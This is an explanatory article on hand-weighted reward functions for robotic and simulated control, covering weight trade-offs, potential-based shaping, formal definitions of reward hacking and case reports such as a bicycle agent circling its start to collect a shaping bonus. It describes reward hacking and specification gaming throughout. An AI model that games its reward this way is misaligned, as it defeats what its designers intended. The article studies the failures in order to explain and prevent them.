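# Failures of Hand-Weighted Reward Functions in Robotic and Simulated Control

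## What a hand-weighted reward function is

A hand-weighted reward function is a formula for scoring the behaviour of a robot or simulated agent while it learns. It multiplies each of several measurements, such as forward speed, energy use and whether the robot has fallen over, by a weight that an engineer chose, then adds up the results. Training pushes the robot towards the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers use these formulas to make four-legged robots walk, robot arms grasp objects and simulated spacecraft land. The method often works, but sometimes the highest-scoring behaviour is one that nobody wanted. For example, an agent may stand still and collect a bonus for staying upright, or incur a safety penalty because the reward for speed is larger.

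### Learning from a score

These systems use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each short time step, the agent observes its situation (joint angles, speed, tilt), takes an action (usually a torque or a target position for each motor) and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and in current work it is usually a neural network. The training algorithm runs the policy many times, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

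One run is called an episode. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) train walking robots in episodes of at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps at 50 steps per second. An episode can also end before the time limit, which is called termination. Early in training, they terminate an episode when the robot's body sinks below 80% of its normal standing height. Termination strongly affects what an agent learns. An agent that falls gets no reward or penalty for the remaining steps, so falling lowers its total reward if those steps would have added to it and raises the total if they would have subtracted from it.

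Training maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Bohlinger and Peters use a factor of 0.99, so a reward two seconds ahead keeps about 37% of its value, and one ten seconds ahead keeps less than 1%.

The reward itself, in many practical applications, has the form

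r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a reward term and each w its weight. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, a paper from Sony, point out that the expected return then splits in the same way, into a weighted sum of what each term brings in over the episode. The weights therefore work like exchange rates. They fix how much energy the agent may spend for a little more speed, or how much speed it must give up for a smoother gait. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies as it was, while changing one weight alone can turn it round. Ishihara and colleagues add that no systematic procedure exists for choosing either the weights or the terms.

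The same kinds of term recur across reward functions. Progress terms reward speed, closeness to a target or following a command. Energy terms penalize torque or power, and posture terms penalize leaning or crouching. Smoothness terms penalize commands that change abruptly from one step to the next. An alive bonus is a fixed reward for every step in which the agent has not fallen or failed. Safety terms penalize collisions, hard contacts and joints pushed past their limits.

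### A short reward and a long one

Walker2D is a standard test problem in which a simulated two-legged figure, moving in a flat vertical plane, has to walk to the right. It runs in a physics simulator called MuJoCo and comes with Gymnasium, a software library of such problems. The documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, gives the reward for the current version, v5, as three terms. With the default weights they come to

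reward = 1 (while upright) + 1 × forward speed − 0.001 × sum of squared motor commands

"Upright" means that the torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and leans by no more than one radian. The episode ends if the torso goes outside these limits; otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps. The walker has six motors, each taking a command between −1 and 1, and driving all of them at full power subtracts 0.006 from the reward at each step. Moving forward at six millimetres per second offsets that penalty, while the alive bonus is worth as much as moving forward at one metre per second.

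The bonus is even larger in the three-dimensional version. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* describes the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. The default reward gives 5 per step for staying up and 1.25 for each metre per second of speed, minus 0.1 times the squared motor commands and a very small penalty for contact forces. A humanoid has to move at four metres per second to get as much reward from speed as from staying upright.

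Under these defaults, the weights and the discount factor together determine whether standing still scores higher than moving, although neither refers to standing still explicitly. Ignoring the small penalties, a policy that stands still for a whole episode collects 5,000 points without discounting. A policy that moves at two metres per second collects 7.5 points per step, but if it falls after 600 steps, it ends with 4,500. With a discount factor of 0.99, the moving policy scores higher unless it falls within roughly the first 110 steps.

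Designers choose such weights by hand rather than deriving them from the task. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users who load their own robot to set the weight of the control cost according to that robot's needs, starting at 0 for prototyping and raising it as needed. Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D*, part of a sister library, leaves the weights to the user. It returns forward speed and control cost as separate numbers, and users recover the ordinary reward by adding them with weights of 1.0 and 0.001.

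Rewards for real robots, or for simulations meant to carry over to real ones, usually have many more terms. Bohlinger and Peters train legged robots to follow speed and turning commands with a 23-term reward. Apart from automatic scaling for size and mass, the reward is the same for all 50 robots in their collection, from small quadrupeds to full-size humanoids.

| Group | What the terms measure | Weights |
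|---|---|---|
| Following commands | Forward and sideways speed; turning speed | 2.0; 1.0 |
| Alive bonuses | One subject to the clip at zero, one exempt from it | 0.05; 0.05 |
| Body penalties | Vertical speed; acceleration; roll and pitch speed; tilt; wrong height | 2.0; 0.0001; 0.05; 10; 30 |
| Joint penalties | Distance from normal pose; position limit; speed limit; speed; acceleration | 20; 40; 5; 0.0004; 0.000005 |
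| Effort penalties | Torque; power | 0.0004; 0.0004 |
| Smoothness penalties | Change in commands; change in that change | 3.0; 0.1 |
| Contact and foot penalties | Self-collision; short steps; paired feet off the ground together; slipping; downward foot speed | 2.0; 3.0; 1.0; 0.1; 0.2 |

The largest weight, on joint limits, is eight million times the smallest, on joint acceleration, but the two cannot be compared directly because they multiply measurements in different units. A joint that accelerates at 200 radians per second squared contributes 40,000 to its term, since the term squares the value, and the small weight reduces this to a penalty of 0.2. A joint that overshoots its limit by 0.05 radians contributes only 0.05, but the weight of 40 raises this to a penalty of 2. (The formula averages over all joints, so the penalty for a single joint is smaller than these figures.) The weights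 therefore give little idea of which behaviour the reward function encourages unless the reader also knows the typical size of each measurement.

The formula also multiplies the penalties and the alive bonuses by a curriculum coefficient, which starts at 0 and rises to 1 as the policy improves, so at the start the policy is rewarded only for following commands. It then clips negative sums to zero, and adds one of the two alive bonuses after the clipping.

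At full penalties, a robot that leans by half a radian with its body 20 centimetres too low loses 3.7 for those two faults alone, while perfect tracking plus the bonus inside the clip adds at most 3.05. Without the clip, a clumsy robot would lose reward at every step, and in any set-up where a fall ends the episode, its best policy would be to fall early. The clip raises any negative sum to zero. Bad and very bad behaviour then receive the same reward, so the robot gains nothing from a small improvement unless it makes the sum positive.

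### Why designers add terms

In principle, a reward function could have a single term that equals 1 when the robot has completed the task and 0 otherwise. But an untrained robot rarely completes a task by chance. If the task is to pick up a cube and hold it in the air for two seconds, an untrained network moves the arm more or less at random and almost never succeeds, and a training algorithm that receives only zeros has nothing to learn from. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a completion flag matches the designer's intent well but can be too sparse for efficient learning, while a reward with added terms is easier to optimise but may favour something the designer didn't intend.

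Designers reward partial progress. *Space Robotics Bench* (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, 2025), a suite of simulated space tasks, rewards a sequence of sub-goals: approaching the target, turning the gripper the right way, making contact, and reaching a stable final state. The agent then receives some signal at every step and learns from far less experience.

The penalties, by contrast, exist because a motion violent enough to break a physical robot's gearboxes has no consequence in simulation unless a reward term penalizes it. Orsula and colleagues list the usual penalties, which cover rapidly changing actions, jerky joints, high contact forces, and the use of energy or propellant. Their landing task gives priority to a low speed just before touchdown, and their excavation task weighs the volume of soil scooped against the dust raised. Ishihara and colleagues worked with a physical robot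 with six telescopic legs that had to stand up from arbitrary poses without hitting its body on the floor. They treated any hip movement faster than two radians per second as dangerous.

Some of these terms express what the designer wants, such as a soft landing. Others, known as shaping terms, only guide or speed up learning, such as a reward for moving a gripper near a cube. The formula does not record the difference, so two terms with the same weight count the same in training whether the designer cares about what they measure or added them only to help learning. Some terms are hard to classify even for the designer. An energy penalty expresses a goal on a battery-powered robot, but in simulation it may only be a way to get a tidy gait. One special form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but an arbitrary bonus may change it. Orsula and colleagues concede that their handcrafted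 rewards may bias an agent towards solutions the designers already had in mind.

### The reward and the designer's own measure

If some parts of the reward are there only to help the robot learn, a high return is not enough to show that the robot does its job, so the designer needs a separate measure. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalizes this distinction. It calls the designer's measure fitness and defines the best reward as the one that leads a learning agent to achieve the most fitness. Under this definition, the best reward need not resemble the fitness measure.

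Singh and colleagues ran an experiment in which an agent's reward could differ from its fitness. The agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They trained agents under 3,240 different rewards, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured fitness over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of these rewards beat the best one based on fitness alone, and every reward that did so penalized the agent for being thirsty.

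The agent's fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only penalties close to that value beat the rewards that ignored thirst. Some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent was thirsty far less often but had low fitness. This is a toy world, and a computer searched through the rewards instead of a person guessing at them. But the experiment isolates the difficulty that engineers face with real robots, where a reward function that includes the right term can still fail if the term's weight is wrong.

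Robotics benchmarks, which are sets of standard simulated tasks for comparing methods, also separate the reward from the measure of success. A benchmark usually comes with a hand-written reward for each task, called the reference reward, but grades the trained policy by a benchmark score, which may measure something different. For the cube, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a reward that adds up reaching, lifting and holding, while the score is the share of attempts that hold the cube for two seconds. Bohlinger and Peters likewise report the error in following speed commands alongside the return and treat the error as more relevant to robotics. In practice, designers write a reward, train a policy on it, judge the behaviour and revise the reward, in a loop known as iterative reward design.

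### Reward hacking

The true reward would express everything the designer wants. Usually nobody can write it down, so the agent trains on a stand-in, the proxy reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. A reward that produces good behaviour on the simulator's terrain may produce bad behaviour on terrain that nobody thought of.

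Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its proxy reward through behaviour that scores poorly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A common example, recounted in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and could close its cameras instead of cleaning. Ordinary optimisation is enough to cause reward hacking, without the cunning that the word "hacking" suggests.

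The general principle is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes how this happens with rewards. The proxy looks sensible at first because it is correlated with the true reward under some ordinary starting policy. As training moves the agent away from that policy, the correlation can break down, and the agent may end up with a lower true reward than it started with.

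Bohlinger and Peters measured a closely related effect. They trained a network to predict the return of altered robot bodies, then searched for the bodies with the highest predicted return. When nothing kept the search near a known good design, the predicted return for one four-legged robot rose from 2.4 to 6.2 over 50 rounds, while its actual return fell from 27.6 to 8.7 (the two figures are on different scales). Their search maximized a learned prediction, whereas a hand-weighted reward is a sum that a person wrote.

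Such sums fail in three ways that matter here. First, an agent can rely on a bonus for its reward, as a humanoid would if it stood still and collected its 5 points per step. Second, it can accept a penalty to gain more from another term. In the 23-term reward, closing a speed error of half a metre per second adds about 1.26, and letting every foot skid at one metre per second subtracts 0.1, so on those two terms alone, skidding raises the total if it closes the error. Third, it can abandon the task. If the penalties for moving outweigh the reward for progress, a robot gets the highest return by staying where it is, or by falling over at once and ending the episode.

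## Theory: how weights and added terms select a behaviour

When a robot gets its highest return by standing still or falling over, the fault is in the reward rather than the training. The mathematics of weighted sums explains much of what engineers encounter when they tune weights, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### What a weight controls

Only the ratios between weights matter, so a reward with two terms has one independent weight, and a reward with 23 terms has 22. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) removes the redundancy by requiring the weights to be positive and add up to 1.

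A term's contribution to the return is its weight times the size of the measurement times the number of steps on which the agent receives it. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, list a reward for a running humanoid in which the largest weight is a penalty of 100 for any failure that ends the episode, such as tipping too far. The robot receives this penalty once, whereas perfect tracking of the commanded speed earns 10 at every step. At 100 steps a second, a tenth of a second of perfect tracking makes up for the penalty. The loss of later reward is a much bigger deterrent, because perfect tracking of speed and turning together earns 15 per step, or 1,500 over an unlimited run at a discount factor of 0.99.

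A term also influences the choice between two policies only if its value differs between them. An alive bonus of any size has no effect on the choice between two gaits that both stay up.

Outcomes need not change in proportion to reward weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who wants a power system to double its average output. Doubling the reward for output may not achieve this. In some cases, outcomes stay the same over a wide range of weights and then change completely.

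### A trade-off that no weight selects

Suppose a robot can stand, walk or sprint, and its reward is progress minus w times energy. Averaged over the steps of an episode, in arbitrary units, standing makes 0 progress and uses 0 energy, walking makes 4 and uses 3, and sprinting makes 10 and uses 6. The designer wants the robot to walk, and looks for a value of w that gives walking the highest reward.

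| Weight on energy (w) | Stand | Walk | Sprint | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Sprint |
| 1.6 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.4 | Sprint |
| 1.7 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.2 | Stand |
| 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | Stand |

Sprinting scores highest when w is below 5/3, and standing scores highest when w is above 5/3. Walking beats standing only when w is below 4/3 and beats sprinting only when w is above 2, so no weight selects walking.

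An engineer tuning this reward would see the robot sprint at a weight of 1.6 and stand still at 1.7, and might reasonably suspect a fault in the training. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) repeats an earlier warning that small variations in preferences can change the solution significantly, and concludes that covering the range of trade-offs with weighted rewards takes a fine mesh of weights and a separate training run for each. In the walking example, even the finest mesh would fail to cover that range.

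Walking is a sensible goal here because it uses half the energy of sprinting and, unlike standing, makes progress. Neither alternative is at least as good on both progress and energy, so walking is Pareto-optimal. The set of all such policies is the Pareto front. But walking yields 1.33 units of progress per unit of energy, while sprinting yields 1.67. A weight subtracts a fixed amount of reward per unit of energy, so any weight low enough for walking to score above standing makes sprinting score higher still.

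Each policy is a point on a plot with energy on the horizontal axis and progress on the vertical axis. Policies with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope w, and a higher line means a higher score. The best policy is the last point the line touches as it slides upwards. This point is always on the outer boundary of the cloud of points, which has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them all. Mathematicians call this shape the convex hull, but Roijers and colleagues use the term for only the part of it that is best under some weighting.

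The straight line from standing to sprinting passes through a progress of 5 at an energy of 3. Walking achieves a progress of only 4 at that energy, so it lies below the line and inside the hull. A more efficient walk that achieved a progress of 6 for the same energy would lie above the line, and any weight between 4/3 and 2 would select it. Whether tuning can succeed therefore depends on what the robot's body and terrain make possible, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

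Roijers and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If the mixed site holds fewer minerals overall, it may fall inside the hull, in which case no pair of prices makes it the most valuable choice.

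### Ways around the gap

One remedy is to change what a term measures instead of its weight. If the reward penalized the square of the energy used at each step, and the robot used energy steadily, walking would score 4 − 9w and sprinting 10 − 36w. Walking would score highest for any w between 2/9 and 4/9, because squaring makes the penalty for sprinting four times that for walking, instead of twice. Designers who square motor torques may thus be making behaviours optimal that a plain energy penalty would exclude, intentionally or not.

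Another option is to judge the totals directly. A rule such as "make as much progress as possible on an average energy of at most 4" selects walking from the three policies. However, rules about totals can't be split into a reward for each step, and standard training algorithms need one. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a rule that scores an agent by the smaller of its two totals. The agent must choose between a reward of (4, 4) and a reward of (0, 5). If it has already received (3, 3), the first is better, because its smaller total becomes 7 rather than 3. If it has received (5, 0), the second is better, because its smaller total becomes 5 rather than 4. The right action depends on what the agent has already received, so a policy based only on the current situation can't always choose correctly.

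In theory, the gap also closes if the robot may choose at random. A robot that sprints in 40% of episodes and stands still in the rest averages a progress of 4 for an energy of 2.4, so it matches the progress of walking and uses less energy. Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, random mixtures of the policies on the hull can match or beat every policy on the Pareto front. If some policy lay above all the mixtures, it would be the best policy for some weighting, and so would already be on the hull.

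The random mixture is rarely useful for a single robot. Suppose a delivery robot must make progress of at least 3 in every episode, and its battery limits its energy use to 4. Walking meets both requirements every time. The random mixture meets both on average but fails in every episode, because the robot either doesn't move or drains its battery.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish between applying a preference to the average outcome over many runs and applying it to the outcome of each run before averaging. The first suits a commuter whose flexible employer lets early days make up for late ones, while the second suits a commuter who is fined for each late arrival and so needs every journey to go well. Hayes and colleagues also describe cases in which randomness is unacceptable whatever the averages, such as a dam controller with some chance of emptying the reservoir onto a town.

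The robot could also alternate within one episode, sprinting for a while and then standing. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work by White in which alternating between two extreme actions beats a steady compromise on both objectives. An agent can repeatedly collect (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1), and taking turns between the first two is better than always taking the third whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. A real robot that kept stopping and starting would spend extra energy on acceleration and put more strain on its gearboxes, so the averages for steady sprinting wouldn't apply. The weighted reward doesn't particularly favour alternating either, because at w = 5/3 every mixture of standing and sprinting scores the same as either alone, and at any other weight one of the two extremes scores higher.

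Rame and colleagues take a pre-trained network, train a separate copy on each reward, and then average the copies' parameters in whatever proportion the user wants. In their tests, which were mostly on language and image models but included locomotion, the averaged networks gave trade-offs close to those from training on weighted sums of the rewards, with far fewer training runs. The method depends on the shared starting point, since averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, as networks for walking robots often are.

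A designer who adjusts weights until the policy is acceptable may still have missed a better one. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a component that has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward that implicitly covered both aims and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining speed and smoothness, and some of its policies were better than those in the first. The designers in the first study could not have known from their own results that better policies existed.

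### Is a single number enough?

These limits are part of a wider dispute about whether a single reward can express every goal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward is sufficient to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They defined reward as one number per step, and thought it could represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They treated methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions to special cases, and preferred a general solution that would also cover them.

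In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue, contrary to Silver and his colleagues, that lists of rewards are the general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They point out that a weighted sum can't reach policies in the concave parts of the Pareto front, where walking lies, and that no single number can represent certain preferences, such as an absolute priority for one objective over another. An agent that has observed only the sum also has little information with which to adapt when its users' priorities change.

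The walking example supports Vamplew and colleagues where the terms are fixed and only the weights can vary. It doesn't refute Silver and colleagues, because the reward with the squared penalty is also a single number and selects walking. Absolute priority is also a less serious problem than it first appears. Among a finite number of policies, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking as putting safety first, so the objection only holds when outcomes can vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues cite two further results. Leike and colleagues showed in 2018 that any given behaviour is optimal under some reward function, but Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that rewards based only on the current situation can't reproduce every possible ranking of policies.

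Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a suitable reward only has to exist or whether someone must also be able to write it. Vamplew and colleagues note that one can describe a squirrel as maximising its survival without learning how to construct a reward that would produce squirrel-like behaviour. An engineer with a list of terms and no systematic way to choose their weights has the same problem, and Vamplew and colleagues have the better case on this practical point.

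Keeping the terms separate also makes failures easier to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has run into a vase. An agent that learned only the sum could report that swerving would have lowered its expected return by 3.451, whereas one that tracked each objective could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then judge whether the robot misjudged the risk or the designer put too much weight on avoiding the dog.

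### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

The terms discussed so far measure things the designer cares about. Shaping terms, which are added only to help the agent learn, can cause trouble even when every other weight is right.

Suppose that a designer places a bonus of 1 along a route to guide the agent towards the finish, and that the agent can go round in a circle and collect the bonus again every 10 steps. With discount factor γ, circling forever is worth

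1 + γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − γ¹⁰)

which is about 10.5 when γ is 0.99 and about 100 when γ is 0.999. The finishing reward comes only once, and the agent discounts it for the time needed to get there. If it is worth 20 and lies 50 steps away, its present value is 12.1 at a discount factor of 0.99, so finishing beats circling. At 0.999 its present value rises to 19, but circling is now worth about 100.

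Designers often raise the discount factor to make an agent give more weight to distant goals. Here, raising it makes the agent abandon the goal, because an endless stream of small rewards gains far more value than one large reward does. Moving the finish farther away has a similar effect. With the discount factor back at 0.99 and the finish 100 steps away, the finishing reward is worth only 7.3, so circling again has the higher return.

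A larger finishing reward would solve the problem in this example. With a discount factor of 0.999 and 50 steps, it would have to exceed about 106. But the designer can't calculate this figure without knowing that the loop exists, and a faster loop or a second bonus nearby would change it.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids the problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, such as how close the robot is to the finish. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

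F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its return. As Jeon and colleagues restate the theorem, adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any choice of Φ. An ordinary shaping term pays the robot for being in a good state, at every step it spends there. F pays it for an improvement and charges it for a decline.

The added rewards cancel over a loop. Suppose the agent goes from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 5, then to one with potential 2, and back to the start. Without discounting, the added rewards are 5, −3 and −2, which sum to 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are 4.95, −3.02 and −2. Discounting the second by one step and the third by two gives −2.99 and −1.96, and the sum is again 0.

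The same cancellation happens along any path. Each potential appears once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Over T steps, only the two ends remain:

total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero and F adds only −Φ(first state) to the return. This amount is the same for every policy, so F can't change their ranking. A loop that begins at a positive potential therefore lowers the agent's return a little, but over an endless run every other route from that state lowers it by the same amount.

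Real episodes end, and the potential left over at the end can change which behaviour gets the most reward. Suppose that reaching the finish gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode at a state with potential 0, while a dead end on the way has a potential of 5. Ignoring discounting, an agent that starts at potential 0 and finishes gets 3 in total. If it waits in the dead end until time runs out, it gets 5 from shaping alone. The designer can fix this by treating the potential as 0 wherever an episode ends, including at falls and other failures, so that the agent loses the 5 on its last step. Without this fix, the agent may get more reward from F by ending an episode early in one state instead of another.

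Time limits complicate this because the agent often can't observe the clock, so it can't predict when the final deduction will come. Many training algorithms handle a time limit by adding an estimate of the reward the agent would have collected if the episode had continued. If that estimate is accurate and includes the later shaping rewards, the leftover shaping reward cancels and the theorem holds again.

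The discount factor in F also has to match the one in the return. Jeon and colleagues tested this kind of shaping on a simulated humanoid and found that discounting in F could make learning unstable. They set γ to 1 in F while keeping 0.99 for the return, and acknowledged that this gives up the strict guarantee. Apart from a constant, the mismatch adds an ordinary bonus of (1 − γ)Φ at every step, which is a hundredth of the potential with the return's γ of 0.99. The loop through 0, 5 and 2 now earns 0.07 per lap instead of nothing. This is small but could matter if the potentials were large compared with the rest of the reward.

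Under the theorem, shaping preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. If the original weights make standing still the best choice, it remains the best choice after shaping. The theorem does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find the best policy in a reasonable time, and a badly chosen potential can still misdirect learning for a long while.

### When can an agent hack a proxy?

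The reward used in training can differ from what the designer wants because of shaping terms or because of misweighting, where the reward has the right terms in the wrong proportions. To identify when such a difference could do harm, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

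Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Suppose the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The wrong weights can't cause harm here, because any two rooms are worth more than any one room under both rewards. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the same proxy becomes hackable. It scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), but the kitchen is worth more to the owner (3 against 2.5).

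The harmless case depends on the robot having only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the original values are no longer safe. Always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom one time in ten has a proxy score of 1.1 and a true value of 1.15. Cleaning only the kitchen has a lower proxy score (1) but a higher true value (2).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost everywhere. Their theorem covers any set of policies that includes every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when only policies with close to the best proxy return are considered, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

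A policy's expected return is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there (with later visits discounted) and added up. Small adjustments to the policy can shift these frequencies in every direction that the environment permits. If two rewards rank policies differently, their returns increase fastest in different directions, so there is always a small adjustment that raises one return and lowers the other.

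Changing the ratio of two weights in a hand-weighted reward changes the direction of the slope, except in special cases such as two terms that always rise and fall together. Any error in the ratio, even in the third decimal place, therefore makes the reward hackable in this strict sense.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that any true reward has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently but still distinguishes between them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line, since along a line a reward can only rise, fall or stay level. The paper is mainly about errors in an agent's model of its environment, such as a simulator, and it derives Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case of a more general result. Simulator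 errors can reverse the order of two policies in much the same way as reward errors, so a designer could get every weight right and still end up with the wrong policy.

### What hackability leaves open

A hackable reward won't necessarily cause harm. Suppose that the right weight on energy in the walking example is 1 and the designer writes 1.1. The proxy gives 0.7 to walking and 0.75 to a robot that sprints in 22% of episodes and otherwise stands still. The true reward gives walking 1 and the mixture 0.88, so the two rewards disagree and the proxy is hackable. But sprinting scores highest under both, so a training algorithm that finds the best policy will do what the designer wants. If the designer writes 2 instead, the theorem does not distinguish this error from the first, but the best policy under the proxy is now to stand still, and the true return drops from 4 to 0.

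Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously. The theorem therefore establishes that harmful disagreements are possible under nearly any wrong weighting, but not how often training leads to them or how severe they are.

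Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the robot's existing behaviour, counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. With walking as the reference, and assuming the correlation holds, a weight of 1.1 passes this test because sprinting has a higher true return than walking, but a weight of 2 fails. This definition is probably more useful to an engineer, although applying it requires knowing the true reward.

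Leaving an attribute out of a reward can be worse than giving it the wrong weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies rewards that cover only some of the attributes that matter. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary, optimising such a reward can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, provided that each further gain in an attribute is worth less and requires giving up more of the others.

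Suppose, for example, that an agent divides 10 units of effort between speed and care, and that the true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts. The best division is 5 and 5, with a value of 3.22. If the designer wrongly gives speed three times the weight of care, the agent puts 7.5 units into speed and 2.5 into care, and the true value falls only slightly, to 2.93. If the reward omits care, the agent moves all its effort to speed. As care approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does the true value.

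The wrong weight has only a mild effect in this example because diminishing returns make the agent shift its effort gradually as the weight changes. The walking example had no intermediate options, so the robot jumped from one extreme to the other. Omitting a term isn't always disastrous either. In the cleaning example with three equally valuable rooms, a proxy that leaves out one room is unhackable, but a proxy that leaves out two is hackable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result shows what can happen under their assumptions, which a particular robot may not meet.

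### Wrong trade-offs and Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four mechanisms behind the law, and none of them fits a wrong trade-off exactly. The closest match is the regressional variant, in which the measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. A misweighted reward likewise equals the true reward plus an error, but the error is a fixed multiple of a known term, not random noise. The extremal variant concerns measures that track the goal in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones. It can describe a weight that suits low speeds and not high ones, but the wrong weight on energy selects the wrong gait from three ordinary ones. The causal variant, in which raising the measure does nothing for the goal, seems not to apply, because the robot's progress is real and the designer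 values it. The adversarial variant requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own aims, and a robot can maximise the sum it was given without having such aims.

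## Case reports: agents that collected a bonus instead of doing the task

Since the 1990s, researchers have reported agents that kept collecting a bonus instead of finishing their task. The best-known cases have passed from one list or lecture to the next, and some details have changed.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), an article for a Danish physics magazine, describes the balancing stage. At each step, the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean, and its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. On average, it fell about 500 times before it learned to stay up for 1,000 seconds.

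Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal a kilometre away. A penalty for falling doesn't indicate where the goal is, and an agent that only stays upright is unlikely to come across it, so they added a reward for riding towards it. At first they didn't penalize riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

Simple geometry shows why circling was rewarded. Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre by which the bicycle gets closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. A circle with a radius of 30 metres is 188 metres long. The bicycle gets 60 metres closer on one half of each lap, which earns 60, and 60 metres farther away on the other half, which earns nothing. Circling thus earns about a third as much per metre as riding straight at the goal. But the straight ride earns only 1,000 before it ends (plus any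 reward for arriving), and without discounting the circling bicycle passes 1,000 after about 3.1 kilometres. Wide circles are also stable for a bicycle, which lowers the risk of a fall.

If the reward also subtracted 1 for every metre lost, a full lap would earn nothing. Potential-based shaping has this effect, apart from discounting. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal. About twenty years later, Le and Chung trained a single agent to reach the target with newer algorithms and no shaping, so the term that caused the problem was probably a workaround for the limits of the learning methods of the time.

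Some retellings have changed details of the bicycle case. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a forum post, describes the agent riding in "tiny circles", but the actual circles were at least 40 metres across. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a widely used list of "specification gaming", her term for agents satisfying an objective as written but not as intended. The list's bicycle entry describes the agent circling the goal, when it actually circled the start.

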